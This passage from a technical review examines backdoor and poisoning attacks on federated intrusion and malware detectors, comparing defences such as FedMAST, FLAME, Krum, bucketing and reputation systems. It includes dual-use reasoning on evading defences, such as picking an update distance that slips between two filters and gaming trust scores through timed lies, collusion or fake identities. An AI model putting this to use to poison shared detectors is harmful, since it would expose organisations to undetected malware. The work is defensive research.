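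Two or more attackers would be much rarer, at under 2%. Mouri and colleagues consider collusion between organizations unrealistic because an intruder would have to breach several well-defended networks and coordinate the attack unnoticed. This seems right for outside intruders, but dishonest members can collude without breaching anything, and a compromised software update from a common supplier could reach several members at once.

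A federation of ten should therefore plan for one attacker, and perhaps two. One can be enough for some attacks. In Fenaux and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a single malicious client out of 20 reached an attack success rate of 97% under Krum and 90% under norm clipping. A real member could not see the honest updates first and would probably do less well, but in a federation of ten it would also make up 10% of the participants rather than 5%.

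Part of the reassuring argument may still hold for the untargeted attacks that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered, since a small federation that noticed a large loss of accuracy could stop training and investigate its few members. A backdoor doesn't cause a large loss of accuracy, so the federation wouldn't have that reason to investigate.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

A defence that stops earlier attacks may fail once attackers know how it works. Adaptive evaluation therefore lets the attacker design its updates against the defence being tested. The result depends on how much the attacker knows and how hard the researchers try to break their own defence.

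*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) presents FedMAST as a defence against stealthy backdoors. It is based on the idea that hiding one sign of tampering tends to create another. For instance, an attacker who keeps the total length of an update normal may have to concentrate the change in a few layers. The coordinator computes 22 features of each update, such as its length, its direction and how the change is distributed over the layers. It compares these features with those of other updates in the round and with those of accepted updates from earlier rounds, and it checks whether pairs of features that normally go together still do. It rejects most updates that fail at least two of these three checks. A separate test tracks whether a client's updates keep drifting in the same way over many rounds.

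Subramanian and colleagues tested the FedMAST defence against six published attacks on CIFAR-10, with one to four malicious clients among the ten in each round. The attack success rate averaged 1.51%, and main-task accuracy averaged 94.84%. The older defences they tested on the same attacks, one or two for each, allowed success rates of 85% to 100%. But FedMAST also rejected 4% to 24% of the honest updates, depending on the attack, and up to 29% when the clients' data differed more.

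An adaptive attack designed against FedMAST succeeded only 1.53% of the time, compared with 32.8% against FLAME and 99.7% against Multi-Krum. This is better evidence than the tests with the six published attacks, but the attacker seems fairly weak. FedMAST's three main comparisons each flagged at least 99.5% of the attacker's updates, even though the attack was supposed to evade them. The attacker also couldn't see the honest updates, FedMAST's thresholds or its stored history, and FedMAST started with 50 rounds of history from training without any attack.

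One of the published attacks aligns each layer of the malicious update with honest updates. Each of the three main comparisons caught at most 1.8% of its updates. Only the drift test stopped the attack, flagging 89% of the updates. When the researchers turned that test off, the attack success rate rose from 1.2% to 24.1%. A more dangerous attacker, who kept this alignment and also hid the drift, might get through. Subramanian and colleagues leave attacks on the drift test to future work.

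Fenaux and colleagues' *Hammer and Anvil* offers a theory of why single defences fail. It describes a backdoor by one number, the distance between what honest and malicious clients send on average:

δ = ‖expected honest update − expected malicious update‖

Outlier detection and robust aggregation, called the anvil, work against backdoors whose distance δ is above some value δ₁. In removal, called the hammer, the coordinator trains the global model a little further on its own clean data, which erases backdoors with δ below some value δ₂. If δ₂ is smaller than δ₁, the attacker can choose a distance between them and survive both defences. Combining two defences of the same kind leaves this gap open, which is the theory's explanation for FLAME's failure. The paper conjectures that some combination of hammer and anvil closes the gap.

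Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on 13 defences but tested only seven of them, so the earlier claim that they broke 13 needs qualifying. They expect the other six defences to fail for similar reasons. In the tests, two malicious clients out of 20 were enough to break FLAME, with an attack success rate of 56%. With eight malicious clients, the rate rose to 98%.

Adding the hammer helped considerably. The coordinator's clean dataset contained 2,000 images, fewer than the average client had. With eight malicious clients out of 20, the attack success rate was 14% for the hammer plus FLAME, 27% for the hammer plus Krum, and 36% for the hammer plus a detector that uses several distance measures. The paper calls these three combinations undefeated because it counts an attack as successful only above 50%, but a malware author might be satisfied with getting one sample in three past the detector.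 Main-task accuracy was also only 75% to 80%, compared with about 85% without a defence. The hammer plus norm clipping failed against four attackers, and the hammer plus a median of group averages failed against two.

These attackers adapted, and they knew more than any real attacker would. But Fenaux and colleagues treat the distance δ as decisive, so they assume that the best attack on the anvil is also the best attack on the combination. An attacker could instead choose a direction that the coordinator's clean data don't affect. If those data contain nothing like the protected malware family, further training on them might leave even a small backdoor in place.

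None of these experiments used malware or network traffic. Both defence papers used only images, and the attack papers that name their data used images, text, purchase records and movement data. Muallem and colleagues used attack traffic, but their attacker didn't adapt, and they haven't yet tested Krum or the median.

Intrusion detectors could be more or less vulnerable than the models in these experiments. Fenaux and colleagues needed two malicious clients to break FLAME on CIFAR-10, but eight on handwritten digits, where they used a smaller network. They suggest that a simple task and fewer parameters leave less room to hide a backdoor. Many intrusion detectors are small models that work from a few dozen traffic statistics, so they might share this advantage. But traffic probably varies more between companies than photographs do between simulated clients, and more variation among honest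 clients gives the attacker more room.

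## How can an unusual honest site be told from a malicious one?

A coordinator usually can't tell an honest site with unusual data from a malicious one by their updates alone, because both can send the same numbers. Most robust aggregation rules favor updates that resemble the majority, so they tend to discard information that only one member has. To distinguish the two more reliably, the coordinator needs other information, such as tests of the models or checks on the training data.

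### Why honest sites disagree

Sites run different devices, so their normal traffic differs. A hospital network carries data from scanners and infusion pumps, which a bank's network would not. Sites in the same industry differ too. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, point out that industrial plants have different equipment, settings and daily cycles, so their honest updates vary widely and an attacker's updates are harder to distinguish from them.

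Security teams also label the same activity differently. One team might mark scans by its own testing tools as benign, while another marks every scan as an attack. The two sites' updates then push the same parameter in opposite directions, even though both sites are honest.

Finally, sites differ in which attackers they face and how exposed they are. Malware that steals card payments may reach a retailer long before it reaches a water company, if it ever does. Herrera Logroño (2026) argues in *Federated Naive Bayes with Real Mixture of Gaussians and Institutional Governance Regularization* that a bank with mature security controls produces different data from a government agency with weaker ones. A defence that removes these differences also removes much of the benefit of joining a federation.

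### When one site sees a new family first

Suppose ten sites have equal weight and one parameter makes the detector flag a new malware family. Site 10 has encountered the family and sends a change of 1. The other nine have not, so they send 0.

The mean is 0.1, so the detector learns a little about the family in each round. The median, Krum, and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end all give 0, so with any of them the detector learns nothing about the family, even after a hundred such rounds.

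A malicious site could send the same 1 to make the detector flag a competitor's harmless program, and the coordinator would again receive nine 0s and a 1. An attacker who wants the detector to keep missing the new family has an even easier task, since it can send 0 like most other sites and the median will discard the honest site's 1.

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) measured this kind of loss without any attackers. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 20 simulated sites, with some digits much rarer than others. When all sites had similar data, accuracy was 98.8% with plain averaging, 98.0% with Krum and 97.7% with the median. When the sites had different data, plain averaging stayed at 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9% and the median to 80.4%. They explain that the classifier had learned only the two or three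 most common digits. For a shared detector, the classes it failed to learn would be the rare attacks.

In an attack called mimic, the malicious sites all copy the update of one honest site. With five attackers among 25 sites and data that differed between sites, accuracy was 64.3% under the median and 37.3% under Krum, compared with 92.7% under plain averaging. The coordinator might notice six identical updates, but it couldn't tell from them which one was the original. In practice, a malicious site would first have to learn the honest site's update, which it normally can't see.

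### The error that no rule can remove

The ten-site example also shows that no rule can always recover the right answer. Suppose the coordinator wants to tolerate one attacker. If site 10 is the attacker, the nine honest updates are all 0, and the right answer is 0. If one of the other sites is the attacker, the honest updates are eight 0s and a 1, and the right answer is their mean, about 0.11. The coordinator receives nine 0s and a 1 in both cases, so any rule will be wrong by at least about 0.056 in one of them.

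The worst-case ratio κ* expresses the same limit by comparing a rule's squared error with the spread of the honest updates. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) writes it as κ. With one attacker among ten sites, no rule can have a κ* below 1/8. In the example, the median's ratio is exactly 1/8 if site 10 is honest, because its squared error is 1/81 and the honest updates' average squared distance from their mean is 8/81. A rule that kept part of the warning would have an unbounded κ*, because it would still be wrong when site 10 is lying and the honest sites agree perfectly, which makes their spread zero.

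A similar limit applies to the whole of training. Allouah and colleagues credit it to Karimireddy and colleagues:

worst-case ‖average honest gradient at the final model‖² ≥ c · (f / n) · G²

Here *f/n* is the attackers' share, *c* is a constant, and *G²* is the allowed dissimilarity of the honest sites, measured as the average squared distance of their gradients from the mean gradient. The remaining error therefore grows in proportion to both the attackers' share and the dissimilarity, and more rounds don't remove it. Allouah and colleagues prove that a robust rule can reduce the squared gradient to 4κG² plus a term that shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

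Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can avoid this worst-case limit if the differences between honest sites are mild or the model is large enough. If one model can fit every honest site's data, the honest updates all shrink toward zero as training approaches that model, so the differences between them shrink too. Such a model might exist when sites have seen different malware families, but not when they label the same traffic differently, because it can't match both labels.

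### Averaging before choosing

Two methods come close to the limit by blending the updates before the coordinator applies a robust rule.

In bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, the coordinator randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group, and applies a rule such as the median to the averages. Averaging in groups of *s* reduces the variance between honest inputs by a factor of *s*. But one malicious member corrupts its group's average, so the attackers' share can rise by the same factor. With ten sites in pairs, one attacker corrupts one of five averages, so its share doubles from 10% of the updates to 20% of the averages.

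Nearest-neighbour mixing, from Allouah and colleagues, is deterministic. The coordinator replaces each update with the average of the *n* − *f* updates closest to it, counting the update itself, and then applies the robust rule. This requires comparing every pair of updates, as Krum does.

The next table extends the example to cases where several sites have seen the new family and send 1. All ten sites are honest, but the coordinator allows for one attacker. The bucketing figures are averages over all possible pairings.

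| Sites that send 1 | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Bucketing in pairs, then median | Mixing, then median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

Neither method preserves a warning sent by only one site. With mixing, part of the warning survives once two sites send it. This makes sense if there is at most one attacker, because the two sites can't both be lying, but two colluding attackers would get through in the same way. The trimmed mean does about as well as mixing here, and its κ is already close to the lowest possible value when there are few attackers.

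Mixing helps the median and Krum more in large federations. Without it, their κ is at least 1, up to a constant factor, even when only one client in a thousand is malicious and the lowest possible κ is about 0.001. Mixing reduces their κ to the order of *f/n*, as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

Allouah and colleagues criticize bucketing because its benefit holds only on average, and an unlucky grouping can leave the aggregation rule much less robust. Bucketing is also limited in small federations, because Karimireddy and colleagues' guarantee for Krum requires fewer than a quarter of the groups to be malicious. With two attackers among ten sites, each group can contain only one site.

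Their experiments also tested centered clipping, which limits how far each update can pull the result away from an initial guess at the average. It reached 98.8% accuracy on the dissimilar data without attackers and 91.5% under the mimic attack. In the ten-site example, clipping at 1 around a guess of 0 would keep the full 0.1. It would also keep a lie of that size, so it limits the harm from either mistake without telling the two sites apart. Karimireddy and colleagues focused on overall accuracy and described backdoors that exploit rare data as an open problem.

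### Comparing the sites with one another

If hospitals and banks send different updates, the coordinator can put them in separate groups and train a model for each, so that a hospital no longer looks like an outlier among banks. But groups in a federation of ten are small, and one attacker in a group of three has a third of the influence on the group's model. A site that resembles no other would be in a group by itself and couldn't learn from the other sites.

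In RADAR (Lavaur et al., 2024), participants test one another's models on their own data. The coordinator groups participants whose evaluations are similar, and a reputation system weights the models within each group.

This kind of testing could help site 10. If its model has only learned to flag one more family, it should do as well as any other model on data from the other nine sites, which is some evidence that the unusual update is harmless. If the update instead makes the detector flag a harmless program, sites that use the program will see false alarms. But a backdoor for a family that appears in none of the other sites' data would pass all nine tests. Testers can also lie about the results, which matters most in small groups.

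FoolsGold makes the opposite assumption and treats too much similarity as suspicious. It compares the directions of clients' updates over many rounds and gives less weight to clients that keep moving in the same direction. It assumes that fake clients controlled by one attacker share a goal, while honest clients have different data. FoolsGold would therefore not reduce the weight of site 10. It would also miss a single attacker, the most likely kind in a federation of ten organizations, and it could penalize honest branches of the same bank. Under the mimic attack, it would probably penalize the copied site along with the clients copying it.

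Nijsse and colleagues tested FoolsGold on an anomaly detector for a water plant, with three of the ten sites malicious. FoolsGold admitted 82% of the updates that came from one kind of fabricated data and all the updates from another. The detector's recall on the attacks the poisoners wanted to hide fell by 4.0 and 6.0 percentage points. The simulated sites were periods from the same plant's records, so the honest sites were unusually alike, which is a difficult case for FoolsGold.

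### Clean examples and security audits

A coordinator with some clean data of its own can test each site's model on that data instead of comparing the sites with one another. In *WeiDetect*, by Sameera K. M., Vinod P. and colleagues (2025), the coordinator calculates each model's F1 score, fits a statistical curve called a Weibull distribution to the scores, and averages only a fixed number of the models that rank highest on that curve.

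A test of WeiDetect used 20 clients, 15% of them malicious, and network traffic labeled by whether it used Tor or a VPN. When the attackers altered 10% of their examples of one class, the share of that class that the shared model recognized fell from 76.1% to 3.6% under plain averaging, but only to 74.6% with WeiDetect. When they altered half, the model still recognized 67.6% with WeiDetect, but none with Krum or Multi-Krum.

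The fitted curve seems to contribute little, because a higher F1 score always gives a higher position on it, so choosing by position is the same as choosing by score. Keeping a fixed number of clients also means dropping the rest, even in a round where every client is honest. Sameera K. M. and colleagues do this deliberately to remove weak honest models as well as malicious ones, since both lower the quality of the shared model.

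WeiDetect's test data consist of examples that a model already classified correctly with more than 90% confidence, so a new malware family is unlikely to be among them. A site valued for its unusual data, such as Site 10, would then get no credit for recognizing one, and could lose its place if its other data were skewed. Results on the study's second dataset don't show whether the method suits intrusion detection either, because the dataset has eight classes of attack and no normal traffic.

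FLTrust has the same difficulty with families that are missing from its root dataset. In the water-plant experiment, it admitted only 8% to 11% of the updates trained on poisoned data and limited the loss of recall to 1.4–2.0 points. But its root dataset came from the same plant as the clients' data, which would not be possible in a federation of different companies.

Audits are another source of outside information. Herrera Logroño combines four measures of a site's security, such as the share of planned controls it has implemented, into a maturity score. The coordinator then chooses site weights that are close to these scores and also give accurate predictions on validation data. On three public datasets, this method had an average F1 score of 0.605, compared with 0.578 for weighting by data volume.

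This is weak evidence that security maturity indicates good data. The three sites were simulated by splitting each dataset, and nothing in the split linked a site's score to the quality of its records. The simulation also included no attackers. Poorly protected sites may well be the first to meet a new attack, so a maturity score could reduce the influence of the members with the most to report.

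### Physical laws as a check on the data

An industrial plant's data can be checked against physics, without comparing it to data from other members. An honest plant can be unusual in many ways, but the water level in its tanks still has to follow the flow in and out, and a pump that is off shouldn't move any water.

Nijsse and colleagues derive such rules automatically from a clean record of a plant's sensor readings. Before each round, a site must show that its training data obey them. The coordinator excludes the site if more than 1% of the time steps in its data break a rule.

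In tests on two small physical water systems and a simulated city network, the check rejected none of 25 honest portions of data. The portion closest to rejection had violations in 0.51% of its time steps, so a stricter limit of 0.5% would have rejected it.

The main attack resembled the Mirai experiment. Malicious sites inserted recordings of real attacks into their training data so that the detector would accept those attacks as normal. Under plain averaging, recall on those attacks fell by 11.7 points in the runs where the poison had a measurable effect. The attackers then adjusted their sensor readings to satisfy the rules, but this distorted the recordings and weakened the poison. The adjustment alone removed 55% of the damage, averaged over five aggregation rules, and the check raised this to 78%. The 95% interval is wide, from 57% to 97%. Of the 60 adjusted batches, 38 still passed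 the check.

The protection depends on what a plant measures. At the treatment plant, nine rules covered 20 of the 35 recorded attacks, meaning those attacks broke a rule often enough for the check to detect them. An earlier set of five rules covered only 12, and after it missed a ten-hour attack, the researchers loosened their criteria. At the second physical system, the rules covered three of 14 attacks. In a separate test on boiler and turbine data, the check admitted everything.

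Zero rejections doesn't yet show that the check is fair to unusual sites, because the honest "sites" were periods from one plant's records, with the same tanks and pumps. Even if the 25 portions had come from 25 independent plants, zero rejections would be compatible with a true rejection rate of up to about 11%. Plants with different tanks would need their own rules, and a malicious plant could falsify the record those rules are derived from. A site could also show the coordinator clean data and train on different data.

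Malware files and office networks have no equally reliable laws. The idea might still work for checking individual examples, such as by running a file in isolation to see whether it does what its label implies.

### How often defences exclude honest sites

A defence that rejects every malicious update can still produce a poor detector. In Nijsse and colleagues' experiments with poisoned data, Krum rejected every malicious update, but recall on the targeted attacks fell by 9.2 points. They attribute the drop to Krum's use of a single site's update.

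*FedSecure* (Alkazaz, 2026) gives similar evidence for intrusion detectors. Its method clusters the updates, discards outliers, and gives more weight to the remaining updates that point in the typical direction. The experiments simulate differences between sites with a parameter α, where 0.1 means that most of a site's examples belong to a few classes. Ten of the 100 sites took part in each round.

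| Method | F1 at α = 0.1, no attackers | F1 at α = 0.1, 40% attackers |
|---|---|---|
| FedProx, for dissimilar data but without a defence | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Krum | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| FedSecure | 0.84 | 0.70 |

Without attackers, the detector scored 0.74 with plain averaging and 0.10 less with Krum. The attackers in the last column flipped labels. Their 40% share would give them a majority in about 15% of rounds, so FedSecure's score of 0.70 is impressive if it can be reproduced.

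However, the paper's figures are not entirely consistent. It reports an F1 score of 0.80 for both FedSecure and Krum at α = 0.1 with 30% attackers, but elsewhere it gives FedSecure 0.75 in that setting, and Krum only 0.64 without any attackers.

FedSecure would probably not help site 10 either. In the one-parameter example, site 10's update is at a distance of 1 from all the others. FedSecure's clustering counts updates as neighbours if they are within 0.5 of each other, so it would discard site 10's update as an outlier. If the update did pass, FedSecure would give it less weight than the others. With the paper's settings, an update in the typical direction gets about 7.4 times the weight of one at right angles to it.

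Alkazaz doesn't report how many honest updates FedSecure discarded. Without attackers, turning off the filter raised the F1 score only from 0.842 to 0.848, so the wrongful exclusions seem to have done little harm overall. But that score covers 34 classes of traffic and could hide the loss of a rare one. The main results for WeiDetect also omit the rate at which it excluded honest models, although it excludes some by design. Subramanian and colleagues report this rate for FedMAST.

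An overall rate of excluded honest updates can hide the repeated exclusion of one site. If a defence excludes 10% of honest updates in a federation of ten sites, it might exclude each site in one round out of ten, which would do little harm. It might instead exclude the same site in every round, and the federation would lose everything that site could contribute. Karimireddy and colleagues similarly argue that a rule should select each honest participant about equally often. A useful evaluation would therefore report exclusions for each site, along with the detector's performance on attacks that only that site has seen.

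In a small federation, the coordinator can also set an unusual update aside and ask site 10 for a few samples of the new malware family. Malware files often contain less private information than network logs, so the site may be able to share them, and other members can then analyze them independently. Doing this every round would take too long, but new families that only one member has seen may be rare enough to make it practical.

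## Can trust and reputation scores keep out bad participants?

A trust score summarizes a participant's past behavior, and others use it to decide how much to rely on that participant. Scores work fairly well against participants who are often wrong in ways that others can check. They offer little protection against lies that nobody recognizes, or against an intruder who takes over a site with a good record.

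### Testing the advisers

In a collaborative intrusion detection network, a detector weights its peers' advice by trust, so it needs to know how good their past advice was. But it may take weeks to learn whether advice on a real alert was right, so the detector also sends test questions, alerts whose correct assessment it already knows. Fung's doctoral thesis treats test messages and ordinary consultations as separate parts of the design. The tests can expose dishonest peers, incompetent peers, and free riders, who use other members' advice but contribute little. Fung and Boutaba list both free riders and malicious insiders as threats in *Design and Management of Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks*.

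The best-known way to turn the answers into a score comes from Fung, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Dirichlet-Based Trust Management for Effective Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks*. Each detector calculates its trust in another from their experience with each other. In the simplest version, every answer is either good or bad, and

trust = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

A peer's trust score is the expected chance that its next answer will be good, if the detector starts by treating every level of reliability as equally likely. A new peer starts at 0.5. Its score rises to 0.75 after two right answers out of two, and to 0.95 after twenty out of twenty. The estimate also becomes more certain, with a standard deviation of 0.19 after two answers and 0.04 after twenty, so tests are most informative for peers with short records.

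The Dirichlet distribution extends this to more than two grades of answer. With *K* grades, the expected share of answers with grade *k* is

(number with grade k + 1) / (total number + K)

and trust is the sum of these shares, each multiplied by the value of its grade. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a near miss 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. A peer with 10 right answers, 6 near misses and 4 wrong answers then has a trust of (11 + 0.5 · 7) / 23 = 0.63.

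### How much two lies cost

If a peer gives twenty right answers and then lies twice, its trust score falls only from 0.95 to 0.88. The longer its honest record, the less each lie lowers the score. After 200 right answers, a peer could tell 49 lies in a row and still have a score of 0.80.

Designers therefore let old evidence fade. *Dirichlet-based Trust Management Model* (2009), a set of slides on the same approach, criticizes an earlier system for using a simple average of past experience and being vulnerable to various attacks. Suppose the detector multiplies its earlier counts by 0.9 before adding each new answer. Twenty right answers now give a score of 0.91, and two lies lower it to 0.74. Two lies in a row bring any peer's score below 0.80, however long its record.

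But lies also lose weight over time, and four right answers are enough to bring the score back above 0.80. An attacker that lies only when its score is above 0.80 can eventually lie in about one of every six answers, while its score moves between 0.74 and 0.81. Forgetting limits how often such an attacker can lie, but it doesn't remove the attacker from the network.

### Attacks on the score

Each of the common attacks on trust has a countermeasure, but the countermeasures also make life harder for honest members.

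| Attack | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Betrayal: a peer builds up trust and then lies | Let old evidence fade | An honest peer loses most of the benefit of a long record |
| On-off behaviour: a peer alternates between lies and right answers | Make trust fall faster than it rises | An honest peer recovers slowly from a temporary fault |
| Fake identities: one attacker runs many peers | Check identities at registration | Someone has to run the registration, and anonymous contributors can't join |
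| Rejoining: a distrusted peer returns under a new name | Give newcomers no weight until they have passed enough tests | The network ignores useful newcomers at first |
| Collusion: malicious peers vouch for one another | Count only direct experience | Every detector has to test every peer itself |
| Recognizing tests: a peer answers tests correctly and lies about real alerts | Make tests from real past alerts and send them the way real questions go out | Peers learn about past alerts, and the detector needs a steady supply of cases with known answers |

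Fake identities and rejoining are dangerous because the basic formula gives newcomers a trust of 0.5. Two new identities with a combined weight of 1.0 can outvote an established peer with a trust of 0.95. A peer whose score has fallen to 0.1 can also increase its influence fivefold by rejoining under a new name. Requiring newcomers to pass twenty tests before their advice counts might discourage an attacker who has to answer by hand, but a program could easily pass the tests for hundreds of identities. Checking identities is therefore a more important protection than testing newcomers.

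If detectors judge their peers only by direct experience, colluding peers gain nothing by praising each other, but each detector has more work to do. In a network of 100 detectors, each one has to test 99 others, which makes 9,900 separate records. Colluding peers can still give the same false answer to a real question, and if each has earned trust through honest answers, all their votes count.

An attacker who can recognize test questions can keep a trust score near the maximum while lying about every real alert. Wenjuan Li, Weizhi Meng, Lam-For Kwok and Horace Ip described such an attack in 2016, in which malicious peers use the messages they collect to identify real requests. If a detector sends each real alert to several peers at once but gives every peer its own test questions, two colluding peers can compare their messages. A message that both received is probably a real alert, so they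 can safely lie about it.

Sending the same tests to several peers would make this comparison useless. A harder problem is that the detector can only test peers on attacks it already understands. A peer that lies about one new malware family can answer every test truthfully, since no test concerns that family. The detector could score the peer's advice on real alerts after an analyst has investigated them, but by then the attack may be over.

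### When advice becomes training data

Bad advice does more lasting harm if the detector also learns from it. *Ataques de Envenenamento de Rótulos contra a Detecção de Zero-Day* (Siervo, Chessio and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a "counsellor network" of three detectors that protect drones. A detector asks for advice when its own classifiers disagree, when none of them has done well on similar data, or when a sample looks unlike anything it has seen. It then adds the sample to its training data with the label it receives and rebuilds its model. If the adviser is also unsure, it passes the question on, and every detector in the chain learns from the eventual answer.

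The detector in the experiment could recognize only normal drone activity and one type of attack. The test contained 500 normal samples and 500 samples of two attacks that only the detector's two advisers could recognize. Both advisers were compromised in the poisoned runs.

| Advice | Accuracy | Attack samples not classified as normal (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 20 |
| Honest | 97.7% | 500 |
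| Each answer has a 50% chance of being false | 58.3% | 219 |
| All answers false | 13.7% | 0 |

Advice that was false half the time still gave higher accuracy than no advice, because the detector had so little knowledge of its own. But with this advice, the detector classified 116 normal samples as attacks, compared with about 31 when it worked alone. When all the advice was false, the detector classified every attack as normal and most normal samples as attacks.

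Siervo and colleagues propose trust scores, consulting several peers, and holding back advised labels until there is more evidence, but haven't tested any of these. Trust scores would probably expose advisers as crude as these. After ten false answers to test questions, an adviser's trust would be 1/12, or 0.08. But if both advisers were compromised, ignoring them would only return the detector to 46.8%, because trust scores can't provide the knowledge an honest adviser would have had. Holding back labels seems particularly useful because, when the detector detects a lie, it could discard that adviser's earlier labels before they enter the model.

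### Reputation in federated learning

A federation's coordinator can keep similar scores for its clients and use them as weights in the average. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow*, distinguish two kinds of federation. In one, the members have agreed in advance to take part and consider each other trustworthy. In the other, the organizers recruit volunteers with rewards and don't know at first whom they can trust. Reputation is most obviously useful for volunteers, but an intruder can still compromise a member under contract and inherit the reputation that the honest site had earned.

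*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) combines three scores for each client. One compares the direction of the client's update with its earlier ones, one measures the update's distance from other clients' updates in the same round, and one rewards regular participation and steady response times. Clients start with a reputation of 0.5, which rises by 0.05 after a round of good behaviour and falls by 0.15 after a suspicious one. A low reputation reduces a client's weight, and the coordinator excludes the client only if its reputation falls below half of a moving threshold.

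This gradual approach suits honest sites with unusual data. If only one of ten sites warns about a new malware family, and its reputation is half that of the others, its warning changes the mean by 0.053, about half the 0.10 change it would cause with equal weights. The median would have discarded the warning. In tests with 100 clients on a set of small photographs, when 30% of the clients sent random noise, accuracy was 85.1% with gradual weighting and 76.7% without it.

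But some of FLARE's details help attackers. With these step sizes, a client caught in one round out of four loses as much reputation as it gains in the other three. The adaptive attacker in the experiments attacked in 30% of rounds, slightly above this break-even rate, so one that attacked less often might do better. FLARE also lowers the threshold when the coordinator flags many clients, to avoid excluding too many during an attack. An attacker could therefore sacrifice a few conspicuous clients to make it easier for others to stay in.

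FLARE also multiplies reputation by the number of examples a client claims to have. In the earlier example of a weight attack, one of ten sites claimed 9,000 examples instead of 1,000 and got half the total weight. If its reputation were 0.5 and the others' were 1, it would still get a third.

FLARE failed most seriously in the experiments against the A Little Is Enough attack, which hides malicious updates within the normal spread. Its F1 score was 0.86 on handwritten digits but only 0.29 on the photographs and 0.23 on house numbers. The paper describes these as scores for detecting malicious clients, but it also reports 0.86 for the photographs when there were no malicious clients, so the scores may instead measure the shared classifier's performance. FLARE did badly under either interpretation. The experiments used only images, and FLARE's design assumes that clients can't create fake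 identities.

### Reputation depends on the filter behind it

*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) connects reputation to a robust aggregation rule. The coordinator blends each update with its nearest neighbours and then applies Multi-Krum. Clients gain reputation when the rule accepts their updates and lose it when the rule rejects them. Reputation also affects how much each client contributes to the blending, but only gradually at first, so that a few early mistakes don't decide the outcome. The coordinator needs no test data because it measures trust by agreement with the filtered majority.

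One test of the method used 20 clients, six of them malicious, and three image collections. Under two backdoor attacks, the method flagged at least 96% of the malicious updates but also rejected 22% to 26% of the honest ones. Nearest-neighbour mixing without reputation gave almost the same results, so reputation added little to detection. With 100 clients, the detection rate fell to 86%.

A rival method, AutoDFL, bases reputation on how much a client's updates improve accuracy. It did well against an attack on overall accuracy. But planting a backdoor barely affects accuracy, and in one test AutoDFL caught only 18% of the malicious updates that did so. A patient attacker could even earn an excellent reputation in an accuracy-based system while planting a backdoor.

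Bouchiha and Blanc also simulated how reputations would change over time, using each defence's measured error rates. With their own method, honest clients finished with reputation scores of around 0.8 and malicious ones with around 0.1. But the simulation gave every honest client the same chance of rejection in each round, which a real filter might not do.

Reputation scores help when a filter's mistakes are random. Suppose the filter rejects a malicious client in 60% of rounds and an honest one in 20%. After 50 rounds, the malicious client has about 30 rejections and the honest one about 10, a clear difference even though no single round proves much. If the filter keeps making the same mistake, more rounds only make the coordinator more confident in the wrong judgment. An honest hospital among banks could lose its good reputation this way, while an attacker whose updates always pass would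 gain one.

### Claimed quality and tested quality

A coordinator could judge a client by the quality of its data instead of its behaviour. In *FedPot*, Albaseer, Abdi and colleagues (2024) studied a federation in which small electricity suppliers train a detector on data from honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract and record attackers. A larger electricity company coordinates the training and pays the suppliers according to what they contribute. Each supplier calculates a quality score for its own data, based on how varied the data are, and the coordinator uses this score to weight the supplier's contribution. The payment gives suppliers a reason to exaggerate their scores even if they don't want to damage the detector.

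The main tests used attack traffic from nine household devices. Eight acted as suppliers and one provided the test data. No supplier had examples of more than two classes of traffic. When some suppliers claimed high quality but sent corrupted models, accuracy fell to 46%. The alternative was to test every uploaded model on separate data and base its weight on the result.

| How the coordinator sets weights | Attacks detected, no malicious suppliers | Attacks detected, with malicious suppliers |
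|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 78.3% | 31.6% |
| Claimed data quality | 84.5% | 34.2% |
| Tested model quality | 85.2% | 81.7% |

Weighting participants by claimed quality was almost as unsafe as weighting them by claimed quantity. On a second dataset, from industrial control traffic, it was worse, with 23.8% of attacks detected compared with 28.2% for claimed quantity. Testing kept the detection rate at 87.3%.

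These results support checking models rather than trusting claims, but the corrupted models were easy to recognize because they performed poorly, unlike most backdoored models. Weighting by test score is also fairly lenient by itself. If seven models score 90% and a bad one scores 50%, the bad one still gets 7.4% of the weight, compared with 12.5% under equal weighting. For new types of attack, Albaseer and colleagues suggest that the coordinator share them anonymously with a few trusted suppliers for confirmation, which adds independent evidence that a reputation score can't replace.

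### What a ledger can and cannot prove

A distributed ledger is a record that many computers copy and extend together, so no single computer can secretly change old entries. It is useful for storing reputation scores in federations without a coordinator, where members might otherwise see different scores or suspect someone of altering them.

von der Assen, Hunkeler and colleagues (2024), in *Reputation System based on Distributed Ledger to Secure Decentralized Federated Learning*, built such a system. Each member compares the models it receives with its own and writes an opinion of every sender to the ledger. A program on the ledger averages the opinions about each member and reduces scores that are far from the median. Members then use the scores to weight one another's models.

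The ledger proves that a member gave a certain opinion at a certain time, but not that the opinion was honest or correct. In a test with ten members, four of them malicious, the malicious members rated one another higher than the honest ones did. One honest member and one malicious member got middling ratings from both groups. The honest group partly accepted that malicious member's models.

Attackers can also make the averages misleading by coordinating their opinions. Suppose the honest members rate one another 0.9 and the four malicious members 0.3, while the malicious members rate one another 1 and choose one honest victim to rate 0. The victim's average is then 0.50 and each malicious member's is 0.53. The penalty for unusual scores might not correct this and could even make things worse for the victim. Von der Assen and colleagues tested an attack on the opinions themselves, and the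 system reduced the attackers' reputation to zero. But those attackers wrote random opinions, which are much easier to recognize than coordinated ones.

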